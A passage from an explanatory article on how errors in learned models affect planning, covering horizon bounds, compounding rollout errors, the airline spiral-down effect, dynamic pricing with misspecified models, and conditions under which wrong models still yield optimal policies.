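A tolerance of 1 equals the most a policy can earn in one step. At this tolerance, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so the safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 33 for δ = 0.001. An effective horizon of 100 steps requires a δ of about 0.0001. Raising the tolerance to 10 extends the horizon for δ = 0.01 from 11 steps to 37.

An analyst who estimates transition probabilities by counting needs about four times as many records to halve the error δ, because sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records. The safe horizon grows with the square root of 1/δ, so doubling it requires a δ four times smaller, and therefore about sixteen times as many records for every state and action.

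When a planner looks beyond the safe horizon, the theorem no longer rules out a large reversal, but one won't necessarily occur. In the paper's example of a reversal just past the limit, the model confuses two actions, one that keeps the process in the rewarding state and one that makes it leave that state permanently with probability δ.

### Why the bounds are hard to use

These results describe the worst case, in which every error eliminates all later rewards. If a mechanic always fixes the broken machine after a week, the same 1 percent error lowers the machine's value from 100 to about 99, rather than to 50. How long an error's effects last can therefore matter as much as how often the model makes one.

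The definition of δ also ignores how far apart two states are. In a typical full-price week, the shop's memoryless model predicts sales of 95.6 units when actual sales are 100. If the state includes the sales figure, the predicted state is never exactly right, so δ is 1, its maximum. The tight bound at a horizon of 100 is then 99. A model that predicted 5 units would also have a δ of 1.

*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes analyses that use the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the predicted and true states are. These analyses depend on K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch an existing difference between states. If every step adds one unit of new error and multiplies the old error by K, the error after n steps is 1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹. After 50 steps, it is just under 10 units for K = 0.9, 50 units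 for K = 1 and about 1,160 units for K = 1.1. A room with a thermostat has K below 1, since it returns to the set temperature from wherever it starts, while a pole balanced on a fingertip has K above 1.

Finally, planners can seldom measure δ, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those missing from the records, such as the shop's repeated sales. Even where records exist, rare events are hard to exclude. A robot would have to repeat a movement about 300 times without dropping a dish before an analyst could be 95 percent confident that the chance of a drop is below 1 percent, and that would cover only one state and action. Luo and colleagues raise the same difficulty and point out that developers train a model to reduce its average error on the data, but a low average error is weak evidence that the largest error is also low.

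### Rollouts drift away from the data

Luo and colleagues therefore give a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error on the recorded data. It needs an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. With rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

gap ≤ √2 · h(h − 1) · √(model error on the data) + 2√2 · h² · √(policy difference)

Both quantities under the square roots are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy difference is the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and it is infinite if the new policy takes an action in some state that the old one never took in that state. It is infinite for the permanent sale, because the shop had always gone back to full price after a sale week.

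This bound is uninformative even for small policy changes. Suppose the old policy holds a sale with probability 0.10 in every state and the new one with probability 0.15. At an effective horizon of 10, the second term alone is 31, although no policy can earn more than 10. The lemma correctly identifies a new source of error, but its bound is far too loose to help a planner decide how much to change a policy.

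A rollout adds to this problem because each prediction becomes the next input. The first step starts from a real state, but the second starts from a predicted one, which may be slightly unlike anything in the records. The model's error there can be larger than the one-step error the analyst measured, and the next step then starts from a state even less like the records. The total error grows because old errors persist and new ones get bigger.

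Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warns that even minor errors can compound in this way until the model is useless for planning. A standard model learns to predict the next real state from the current real state. Talvitie's method, Hallucinated Replay, also trains the model to predict the next real state from its own flawed predictions, so that it learns to correct its errors. He proves that the quality of the resulting plans is more closely related to a model's ability to correct itself than to its one-step error.

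The same problem affects current robot world models. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts short video clips from recent frames and the robot's movements. The model learned to predict from real frames, but in a rollout it predicts from its own earlier clips. Within seconds, a bowl on the table can turn into a shapeless blob. More training of the same kind would not help, because real frames never contain the model's mistakes.

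Bardhan and colleagues had the model generate up to nine clips, then sampled 16 possible continuations and adjusted the model toward those that looked most like the real recording. Over rollouts of about 11 seconds, this reduced a standard measure of visual error by 14 percent on the external cameras, and the new model beat the old one in about 98 percent of paired comparisons. Both models still got worse as the rollout went on. The team also tried a simpler method, closer to Talvitie's, which trained the model to predict the true frames from its own flawed earlier output. This scored almost as well, so much of the benefit may come from training on flawed inputs.

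*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews these and other remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. It predicts that the problem will be worst in tasks with a lot of physical contact, where a tiny difference in position can determine whether a gripper holds an object or knocks it over.

### Planning less far ahead

When a model's errors grow with the horizon, a planner can reduce their harm by shortening the horizon, but it then neglects later rewards. Suppose the real effective horizon is 100 and the planner uses a shorter horizon m. The neglected rewards are worth at most 100 − m, and the loss from the model's errors is at most twice the tight bound at horizon m. The table gives the sum of these two bounds.

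| Planning horizon | Largest possible loss, δ = 0.01 | Largest possible loss, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| 40 | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 18.0 |

The total is lowest at a horizon of about 40 for the less accurate model, but the planner should use the full horizon with the more accurate one. The totals are too pessimistic to use as forecasts.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner with little data should use a shorter effective horizon. A shorter horizon gives the planner fewer chances to find shortcuts that exist only because of errors in a learned model. Researchers now call this problem planner overfitting, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits Jiang and colleagues with being the first to isolate it.

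An agent can also shorten the model's rollouts without shortening the planner's horizon. Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm (1990) did this with single-step rollouts. The best-known version with longer rollouts is MBPO, which Janner, Fu and colleagues presented in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). The agent acts in the real environment and stores every state it visits. It then picks stored states at random, runs the current policy inside the model for k steps from each, and improves the policy using the simulated steps. It doesn't need to simulate the rest of the task because it also learns a value function, an estimate of the total reward to come from any state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a model that the agent trusts only for short stretches near states it has visited, while the value function accounts for the long run.

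Janner and colleagues wanted a theorem that would tell them the best k, and their first attempt recommended k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The reason is visible once the terms of their bound are rearranged. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and the old one's, and ε_m the model's error on data from the old policy. Apart from a common factor, lengthening the rollouts from k steps to k + 1 changes the guaranteed loss by

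−γᵏε_π + (ε_m + 2ε_π)

The first term is the benefit of replacing an old step with a simulated step under the new policy. The second is the assumed loss from the model's error, which is always larger because the proof assumes that the error rises steeply as the policy changes.

The researchers measured this rise by training models on data from one policy and testing them on later policies without retraining. The error rose, but more slowly for models with more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's error under the new policy, the change becomes −γᵏε_π + ε_m′, and longer rollouts reduce the guaranteed loss while ε_m′ is smaller than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m′ = 0.08, this holds for about the first 22 steps. The argument for short rollouts therefore depends on the measured generalization of particular models, and the result could differ for another model or task.

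MBPO learned from less real experience than earlier methods with a learned model, and its final performance matched that of the best methods without one. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its rollouts start at one step and grow to as many as 25. But in experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned from fixed datasets using models that predict one step at a time, with rollouts of one to five steps, and on most tasks they did best with one or two. A model that predicted whole sequences at once kept its performance with rollouts of 31 steps. Such a model doesn't use its own predictions as input within a sequence, but, as Luo and colleagues note, predicting many steps together is harder to learn and can produce larger errors.

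### The cost of a short horizon

A planner that looks too few steps ahead can fail even with a perfect model. Suppose the shop has the true demand table but considers only this week's revenue. After a full-price week, a sale brings in $1,120 and full price $1,000. After a sale week, another sale brings in $770 and full price $600. The shop therefore holds a sale every week, which was the best policy under the memoryless model, and ends up with $770 a week. Looking two weeks ahead is enough to keep the price at $10, because the dip after a sale lasts only one week. The catalogue company would need to look much further ahead, since a mailing may bring in revenue a season later.

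Branched rollouts avoid this mistake only if the value function is right about what happens after the rollout ends. For a rollout of H steps, the agent estimates a policy's value as

simulated rewards over H steps + γᴴ × estimated value of the final state

At γ = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. The estimated return of a short rollout therefore depends almost entirely on the value function, which has errors too. When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, it can't try an action that it overrates, so one overestimate can inflate others without being corrected.

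In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue that this can make long rollouts safer than short ones. Their method, Neubay, trains 100 models on the same data. Each rollout follows one model and stops when disagreement among all 100 exceeds a threshold. At the loosest setting, the threshold is the largest disagreement on any step in the dataset, and on most tasks a quarter of the rollouts last at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The table gives average scores on 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, where a score of 100 is roughly the level of an expert policy.

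| Share of recorded steps below the threshold | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

When stricter thresholds cut rollouts short, the value estimates rose far above the policies' actual returns. Long rollouts also required a change to the models. In a simulated running task, for example, the predicted states grew without limit after about 10 steps. The researchers fixed this by adding layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals and so limits how far one step can move the state.

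The experiment doesn't show that long rollouts are better for every planner. Neubay deliberately leaves out the uncertainty penalties that most methods of this kind use to reduce overestimates, and the best method with such penalties scored slightly higher on the same 12 datasets, at 83.6. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which a planner with only recorded data can't do.

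Long rollouts have a second advantage when the reward comes late. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies on tasks that reward only success at the end. Longer rollouts gave better policies within the range it tested, possibly because more of them reached a success the policy could learn from. But late rewards don't make the model more accurate. Neubay fell furthest behind competing methods on a set of mazes where a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal. It averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competing method with a learned model. Ni and colleagues blame narrow data and frequent physical contact, which make the robot's movements hard to model, and rare rewards, which make exploration hard.

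## What happens when a wrong model is refitted on its own results

In the examples so far, an analyst fits a model once and then plans with it. Companies usually refit their models as new results come in. The new data reduce sampling error, but they may not correct the errors of a misspecified model, because the policy computed from the model determines what data the company collects next.

### Refitting the shop's model

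Suppose the shop adds each week's sales to its 100 weeks of records, recalculates average sales at each price, and charges the price with the higher predicted revenue. The model still doesn't account for last week's price, and at first it predicts higher revenue from a sale.

| Week | Price | Units sold | New prediction for a sale | New prediction for full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sale | 160 | $1,120 | $956 |
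| 2–11 | Sale | 110 a week | falls to $953 | $956 |
| 12 | Full | 60 | $953 | $952 |
| 13 | Sale | 160 | $961 | $952 |
| 14–15 | Sale | 110 a week | falls to $945 | $952 |
| 16 | Full | 60 | $945 | $948 |
| 17 onward | Full | 100 a week | $945 | rises toward $1,000 |

From week 2, every sale week follows another sale week and sells only 110 units, which gradually lowers the sale average. After week 11, the prediction for full price is ahead by about $2, so the shop tries it. But customers have stocked up and buy only 60 units, and the shop goes back to sales for three weeks. The second trial also sells 60 units, but by then the prediction for a sale has dropped far enough for full price to stay ahead.

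By the end of week 16, the shop has earned $3,320 less than it would have at permanent full price. It now has the right policy, but its model still wrongly predicts 135 units for any sale week, whatever the price was the week before. Since the shop holds no more sales, it will never collect the data to correct this. If the manager later wants a one-week sale to clear stock, the model will underestimate that week's sales by 25 units and fail to predict the drop in sales that follows.

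A longer history makes the recovery slower. With 1,000 weeks of the same records, the shop would hold sales for 91 weeks before trying full price, at a cost of more than $20,000.

Dropping old records to speed this up can make the outcome worse. Suppose the model is fitted only to the latest week at each price. The shop holds a sale for two weeks, sees revenue fall to $770, and switches to full price in week 3. That week follows a sale and brings in $600. The shop returns to the sale price, and from then on the fitted revenues are $770 for a sale and $600 for full price. The shop therefore holds a sale every week, which was the worst of the three policies compared earlier.

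### The spiral-down effect

Refitting can make an airline's tolerable policy much worse. An airline that sells the same seats at a full fare and a discount fare has to decide how many to hold back for full-fare customers. This number is called the protection level. With a protection level of 70, the airline stops selling discount tickets when 70 seats remain.

In 1972, Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed a rule for setting it. Holding back one more seat gives up a discount fare and earns a full fare only if enough full-fare customers turn up. The airline should therefore keep adding protected seats until the expected gain no longer covers the discount fare, which happens when

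probability that full-fare demand is at most the protection level = 1 − discount fare / full fare

If the full fare is 1 and the discount fare is 0.7, the right side is 0.3. The airline should protect enough seats to cover full-fare demand on 30 percent of flights. On the other 70 percent, it will turn some full-fare customers away.

The rule treats full-fare demand as independent of what else is on sale. But flexible customers take the discount when they can and pay the full fare only if they have to, so full-fare demand depends on the protection level, an instance of the Lucas critique. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyse what happens if the airline estimates full-fare demand from past full-fare sales anyway. When it offers more discount seats, flexible customers take them and full-fare sales fall. The airline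 then lowers its forecast, protects fewer seats on the next flight, and sells even fewer full-fare tickets.

Their worked example appears in an earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004). A plane has 100 seats, and the fares are 1 and 0.7. The revenue manager believes that an average of 75 discount-only customers book first, followed by an average of 75 full-fare customers, both Poisson distributed. Littlewood's rule then gives a protection level of 70. In fact, 50 discount-only customers book first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who want only the full fare. If discounts sell out before the flexible customers arrive, an average of 100 people want full-fare tickets, for which the rule gives the best protection level, 95.

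The revenues below follow from the paper's assumptions, in units of one full fare.

| Protection level | Where it comes from | Expected revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Best possible | 96.5 |
| 70 | The manager's original model | 91 |
| 0 | Refitting on full-fare sales | 71 |

Refitting the model raises the airline's loss from about 6 percent of its revenue to about 26 percent. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated a manager who starts at a protection level of 100 and adjusts it a little after every flight, and the level falls to its worst possible value. Standard updating rules raise the level when full-fare sales exceed it and lower it when they don't. In this example, discounts nearly always sell out before the full-fare-only customers arrive, which leaves only the protected seats for them. Full-fare sales therefore rarely exceed the protection level, so the rules rarely raise it.

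Recording sales instead of demand and ignoring flexible customers both contribute to this fall. If the manager could count everyone who asked for a full-fare ticket after the discounts ran out, refitting would lead to the best level here. A full count wouldn't be enough in general. If the flexible customers book first, the best policy is to sell no discount tickets. But if the manager starts there and applies the rule to a full count of demand, the level drops to 95, which gives five flexible customers a discount they didn't need. The next count is about five lower, so the level drops to 90, and it continues down to about 47, where nearly all the flexible customers fly at a discount.

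Recording sales instead of demand can also cause a spiral on its own. In *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), a stock manager orders according to a forecast that ignores stockouts. Each stockout lowers recorded sales, which lowers the forecast and the next order, making another stockout more likely. According to the paper, a real manager would step in before the shelves emptied. Better statistics can also help. *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy* (2010) estimates demand from such incomplete sales records and proves that, under its assumptions, the protection levels converge to the best one.

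### Why the shop recovers and the airline doesn't

A planner keeps choosing actions that it overrates, so its records tend to correct those errors, but it avoids the actions it underrates and gets no data about them. When the shop holds permanent sales, it discovers that its model overrates them. The airline's model underrates full-fare demand, so the airline protects fewer seats and then has fewer full-fare sales to record.

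The direction of the original error doesn't determine whether refitting corrects it, though. The shop that remembers only the latest week also starts out overrating sales, but one bad week makes it underrate full price, and it never tries full price again.

A more informative test is to suppose that the company already follows the best policy and work out what the next refit would do. If the shop always charges full price, it sells 100 units a week, so its prediction for full price rises and it has no reason to change. With a protection level of 95, the airline records at most 95 full-fare sales, and fewer on about three flights in ten, so its next estimate is lower and it abandons the best policy. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because the company also has to reach the best policy. The forgetful shop would keep charging full price if it ever did so for two weeks in a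 row, but it never does.

A wrong model can pass both parts of the test if the company collects the right data. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, consider a seller who fits a straight line to a curved demand function. In each round, the seller charges the price that the line recommends, then a slightly different one, and refits the line to those results alone. The line is then wrong over most of the range but has nearly the right height and slope at the current price. If λ(p) is demand at price p, r(p) = pλ(p) is revenue, and a prime marks a slope, then without random noise the next price is approximately

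next price = p − r′(p) / (2λ′(p))

Demand falls as the price rises, so λ′ is negative. The formula therefore moves the price in the direction that increases revenue, and stops only at the best price, where r′ is zero. In the paper's illustration, the probability that a customer buys is 1/(1 + e^(p − 4.1)), and the best price is 3.28. Starting from a price of 8, the formula gives 4.51, 3.09, 3.42 and 3.20, and then settles at 3.28.

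The seller has to estimate both of the line's parameters. Suppose the seller instead fixes the line's height at 1 for a price of zero, which assumes that everyone would take the product for free, and estimates only the slope, using one price per round. The assumption is almost true, since the real figure is 98 percent. Yet the price ends up alternating between about 3.63 and 4.72, and average revenue is 15 percent below the best possible. With other demand curves or fixed heights, the price can instead settle at a wrong value. Besbes and Zeevi warn that a seller who sees prices oscillate like this may conclude that the market keeps changing, when demand has stayed the same.

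The positive result assumes that demand doesn't curve too sharply and that it depends only on the current price. The second assumption isn't true of the example shop.

### How one airline worked around its own models

A real company also has people who notice bad prices and intervene. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) studies a large US airline that gave the researchers its demand models, forecasts and pricing code. The 2023 revision of the working paper describes two years of data on nearly 300,000 flights across 470 domestic routes.

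The airline's pricing department draws up the list of fares, and its revenue management department forecasts how many tickets would sell at each fare. A seat-allocation rule then sets how many of the remaining seats to offer at each fare. The demand models treat every flight as a separate product, so they don't allow for customers who switch from the morning flight to the afternoon one when the morning fare goes up. The allocation rule doesn't use competitors' prices. It also lumps all future demand into a single period and doesn't account for being run again the next day.

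These simplifications tend to make the rule undervalue seats the airline could sell later, and so set fares too low. When a flight isn't likely to fill up, the rule offers the lowest fare on the list, whatever it is. In 98 percent of the sample, the airline's own demand models predicted that a higher fare than this one would have brought in more revenue.

The analysts know that the system sets low prices, but they can't change the rule or the list of fares, so they inflate the forecasts instead. A higher forecast makes the rule hold back more seats for later customers, which raises today's fare. Forecast bookings were on average 15 percent above actual ones, with the gap nearly 25 percent well before departure and 8 percent close to it. Even after this adjustment, the airline's demand models implied that fares were too low on 38 percent of flights.

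The analysts' adjustments work against the kind of downward pressure that drives a spiral. But the study doesn't follow a forecast through successive refits, so it doesn't show whether the airline's fares would have spiralled down without the adjustments.

To test whether correcting the inputs would help, Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated their own demand model, which allows customers to switch between flights, for 39 routes on which the airline had no nonstop competitor. They then ran the airline's allocation rule on simulated customers. When they removed every fare that the airline's models identified as too low, ticket sales fell by 23.5 percent and revenue by about 5 percent. Those models are wrong about customers, and the forecasts already contain an upward correction, so raising fares as well pushes prices too high.

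Making the forecasts more accurate while leaving the fares alone also lowered revenue. Inflating the forecasts further raised it, but the bias would have to grow by more than half for a gain of less than 1 percent. The researchers suspect that the airline wouldn't accept this, because it also judges analysts on the accuracy of their forecasts. They conclude that neither department can do better by changing its own inputs alone. The evidence is incomplete, since they tested only one new list of fares and a uniform scaling of the forecasts, and all the revenues come from their own demand model. Still, the results are a good reason not to expect that replacing one part of such a system will raise revenue. On the routes where the researchers could compute it, fully optimal pricing would have brought in about 14 percent more than the current practice, but that would mean replacing the whole system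 at once.

We also can't guess in advance whether a useful bias will be upward or downward. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) simulates EMSRb, the usual extension of Littlewood's rule to more than two fares. When demand was higher than forecast, switching to the correct, higher forecast lowered revenue, whereas higher forecasts raised revenue at the US airline. With a variant of EMSRb that allows for customers who trade down to cheaper fares, the correct forecast helped whether the original was too high or too low.

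### Modelling how customers choose

The most direct remedy for spiral-down is a customer-choice model, in which demand for one ticket depends on which other tickets are on sale. The most common one, the multinomial logit, gives every option a positive weight. The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options, including buying nothing. Suppose a discount ticket has a weight of 3, a full-fare ticket 1, and buying nothing 1. With both tickets on sale, 60 percent of customers choose the discount and 20 percent the full fare. If the airline closes the discount, 50 percent choose the full fare. An airline using this model can therefore account for the extra full-fare sales it would gain by protecting more seats, and it doesn't mistake low full-fare sales during a discount for low demand.

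Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010), in *Choice-Based Revenue Management*, tested this approach with a major US airline on routes between New York and Florida. They estimated how customers weighed price, arrival time and departure day, then simulated sales under different seat-allocation policies. Policies that allowed for customer choice earned between 1.4 and 5.3 percent more on average. The simulated customers followed the same choice model that the policies used, so these gains are model values and the real gains could be smaller. The researchers found that the larger gains remained when the parameters were wrong by around 25 percent, but they didn't test a wrong form of model. In some markets, the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

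Estimating a choice model is harder than averaging past sales. Airlines record bookings but mostly have no record of people who looked at a flight and didn't buy. An hour without a booking could mean nobody was interested, or that ten people found the fare too high. Vulcano and colleagues inferred the missing customers statistically, and their estimates were less accurate on the airline's data than on larger simulated datasets. They also tried to include competitors' fares, but the data were so incomplete that the estimates got worse.

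Choice models can be misspecified too. *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, by Cao, Kleywegt and Wang, shows bookings for a flight with eight fare classes, of which Class 8 is the cheapest. When all eight are on sale, Class 8 gets more than 60 percent of bookings, and Class 7 gets fewer than Class 6. When Class 8 closes, Class 7 becomes the cheapest, gets more than 60 percent of bookings, and far outsells Class 6. The standard multinomial logit can't reproduce this with any set of weights, because in that model the ratio between the sales of two tickets doesn't depend on what else is available.

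The solution is to give each ticket a higher weight when it is the cheapest one available. *Demand Estimation from Sales Transaction Data* (2020) proposes a similar extension with one extra parameter. But an analyst has to notice the problem first, and refitting the standard model would only produce the weights that fit the pattern least badly.

Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, measured how much revenue a hotel loses when its model of guests' choices has the wrong form. In their simulation, calibrated on 61,619 bookings, a program learns to set prices by trial and error, but the effect of a price isn't known until guests have had up to 14 days to cancel or change their bookings. One version of the program waits for those outcomes, and another uses a choice model to predict them immediately. In a stable market, the researchers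 found no detectable difference between the two. When the market changed in ways the choice model could still represent, using the model raised revenue significantly in 5 of 10 scenarios, by up to 12.4 percent. When simulated guests violated the model's basic assumptions, using it lowered revenue by 1.4 to 2.6 percent. The choice model stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether refitting would have reduced or increased that loss.

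Choice models also make the optimization much larger. An airline must choose which combination of fares to offer, and eight fare classes on one flight allow 255 combinations. Connecting flights multiply the number. Cao and colleagues prove that, under their model, the airline only needs to consider combinations that include every fare above some cutoff, which leaves eight combinations for a single flight. Other choice models don't always allow such a shortcut.

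### Varying prices on purpose

Even a correct model of customers needs data on options the company rarely uses. Deliberately varying prices is the surest way to get such data, but every test at a poor price loses revenue. Besbes and Zeevi simulated their straight-line seller with price tests of different sizes. The table shows the share of the best possible revenue the seller earned over 1,000 periods in the noisier of their two settings.

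| Size of price tests | Demand is a straight line | Demand is exponential | Demand is logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| Medium | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| Large | 87% | 97% | 96% |

Large tests cost the seller about 4 percent of revenue when the straight-line model is right, but small tests cost more, up to 16 percent, when it is wrong. Some of this may come from the direction of the tests, because the seller starts at a price of 1 and always tests upward. The best price under both curved functions is at least 1, so a large test is often an improvement in itself.

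The cost of learning per period falls slowly. Besbes and Zeevi prove that the seller's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so the average loss per period roughly halves when the number of periods quadruples. Earlier work had shown that no seller can do fundamentally better, even one who knows that the demand curve is a straight line.

A shop whose customers remember prices has to design its tests more carefully. A one-week sale looks like a success if the shop stops measuring before the dip that follows. A two-week sale supplies the missing data on repeated sales. It brings in $2,490 over three weeks, including the dip, instead of $3,000, so the test costs $510. If weekly sales typically vary by 20 units, one such test has about a 1 in 20 chance of showing more than 143 units, which would make a permanent sale wrongly look best. Running the test four times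 would make that mistake very unlikely and cost $2,040, still less than the $3,320 the shop lost by refitting. But the new data would help only if the shop also added last week's price to its model.

An airline could similarly raise the protection level on a few randomly chosen flights and see whether full-fare sales go up. In the example from Kleywegt and colleagues, raising the level from 70 to 95 earns about 5.5 full fares more per flight. If the manager's original model had been right and no customers were flexible, the same test would cost about 11 full fares per flight in empty seats.

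## Which errors change the decision

Experiments like these cost money, so a company needs to know which errors in its model are worth correcting. An error changes the planner's policy only if it changes which action looks best in some state.

Suppose a second analyst gives the shop a model that includes last week's price but gets every demand figure wrong by 30 units.

| | True demand | Second analyst's model |
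|---|---|---|
| Full price after full price | 100 | 130 |
| Full price after a sale | 60 | 30 |
| Sale after full price | 160 | 190 |
| Sale after a sale | 110 | 140 |

In this model, charging full price every week brings in $1,300 a week, running a sale one week in ten brings in $1,203, and a permanent sale brings in $980. All three figures are far too high but in the right order. The memoryless model was off by an average of only 7 units on the shop's records, but it ranked the same policies in reverse.

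### Prediction scores and control

Developers usually train a model to predict well and then use it to earn rewards. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this discrepancy in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it on two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a controller keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it, and in half cheetah, it makes a two-legged figure run.

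The researchers trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah. They scored each model by its likelihood, which is high when the model gives high probability to the next states in a recording, and by the average reward its planner earned in ten trials. On recordings of expert control, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On recordings spread over the whole range of states, likelihood and reward had no clear relationship. A planner that keeps the pole nearly upright needs accurate predictions near that position, but a likelihood averaged over every position mostly measures accuracy at other positions.

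"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment on a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to expert level. A search program adjusted the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. A model with a high likelihood can therefore still produce a bad controller. But the search was designed to find such a model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

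More recent experiments support this. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a learned model of a spacecraft-landing game kept getting more accurate during training, but the score of a planner using it sometimes peaked and then collapsed. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added the same planner to two learning algorithms whose models had similar errors. The planner improved one on nearly all of a standard set of control tasks and consistently made the other worse.

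*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that developers repeat the mismatch when they judge robot world models by how realistic the video looks. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers for judging the simulated people used in robot training by how closely they resemble real people rather than by how much the robot learns.

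A more accurate model can still improve decisions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent predicted the result of each action it was considering and picked the one whose result a learned value function scored highest. It reached 61.7 percent with an untrained model, 66.4 percent with a model trained to predict observations, and 70.4 percent with the true results. The 4.7-point gain from training is modest, given that another comparison in the paper had a standard error of 2.5 points.

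Training agents to predict can also help for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained some agents to predict mismatched observations. These agents predicted much less accurately than agents trained on the right observations, but they still did substantially better at their tasks than agents with no prediction training.

### A condition for finding the best policy

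Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, work out what a model has to get right. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy would earn in the world from state s. The best action in s is the one with the highest

r(s, a) + γ × expected V* of the next state

A planner with a wrong model gets a different number for the second term. It still finds the best policy if

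expected V* in the world − expected V* in the model = Δ

where Δ is the same constant for every state and action. The model then shifts the scores of all actions by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The error recurs at every later step, which puts the model's value for each state off by γΔ/(1−γ). If γ is 0.99 and Δ is $1, the model undervalues every state by $99 and still gives the best policy.

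The condition applies to the values of the predicted states, so the states themselves can be wrong. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth $0 or a state worth $100. A model that always predicts a state worth $50 meets the condition, even if that state never occurs. Anand and colleagues prove that, under a technical assumption, some model that predicts a single next state is enough to find the best policy even when outcomes are random.

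The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The error can differ between actions as long as the best action still ranks first, and the paper gives a weaker condition that covers such cases. Neither condition makes a model fully faithful. V* is the value under the best possible decisions from the next step on, so a model that gets V* right can still misrank two inferior policies.

### A battery that trades with the grid

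Anand and colleagues illustrate the condition with a home battery whose charge must stay between 0 and 1. At each step, the owner can buy up to 0.25 units of energy at a price of 2 or sell up to 0.25 at a price of 1. The household's own production and consumption add a random imbalance between −0.05 and 0.05, which averages zero:

next charge = charge + amount bought or sold + imbalance

A charge outside the limits carries a high penalty, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The model leaves out the imbalance, so it predicts the average next charge exactly, whatever the owner does. More data could not improve that prediction.

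Suppose the charge is 0.02. In the model, the owner can sell all of it and leave the battery empty forever at no cost. In the world, the imbalance is negative half the time, and a negative imbalance would push an empty battery below zero. The owner needs a charge of at least 0.05 after trading to be sure of avoiding the penalty, so the safe action is to buy 0.03 units, whereas the model's best policy is to sell 0.02.

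The model's best policy also sells too readily when the battery is fuller. Energy sold now for 1 may have to be bought back for 2. Suppose that in ten steps the owner will either need a stored unit, which saves a purchase at 2, or sell it for 1. After discounting, these outcomes are worth 1.81 and 0.90 today. Keeping the unit is better than selling it now if the chance of needing it is above about 11 percent, but in the model that chance is zero.

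The condition fails here because the gap between world and model isn't constant. Where V* is close to a straight line, its average over the possible imbalances is about the same as its value at the average charge, so the gap is near zero. When the charge is close to empty, some imbalances lead to the penalty, and the gap is large. Anand and colleagues solved both versions with dynamic programming and found that the policies differed substantially.

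### When predicting the mean is enough

A model of the mean gives the best policy if the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and random noise of constant variance σ² is added to the state. In one dimension, the optimal value then has the form V*(s) = c − ps². If the mean prediction is m, the expected value of the next state is

c − p(m² + σ²) = V*(m) − pσ²

The gap is −pσ² for every state and action, so the condition holds. The model overvalues every state by the same amount.

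Anand and colleagues extend this result approximately to systems that settle into a narrow range where the value function is smooth, such as a machine that a controller holds at a set temperature. They expect more trouble when the goal is to maximize profit or minimize cost, because the best policy may keep the system moving or push it against a limit, as it does with the battery. A shop that can run out of stock has a similar limit.

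Their second experiment controls the heat pumps in a simulated Norwegian house. They started with a linear model of the mean and used reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters to reduce the combined cost of electricity and discomfort. Performance improved by about 9 percent. The simulated house was the same linear model with noise added, so the starting model's only error was leaving out the noise. But the controller planned only 12 hours ahead, and part of the gain may have come from compensating for that short horizon.

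### Training a model for its decisions

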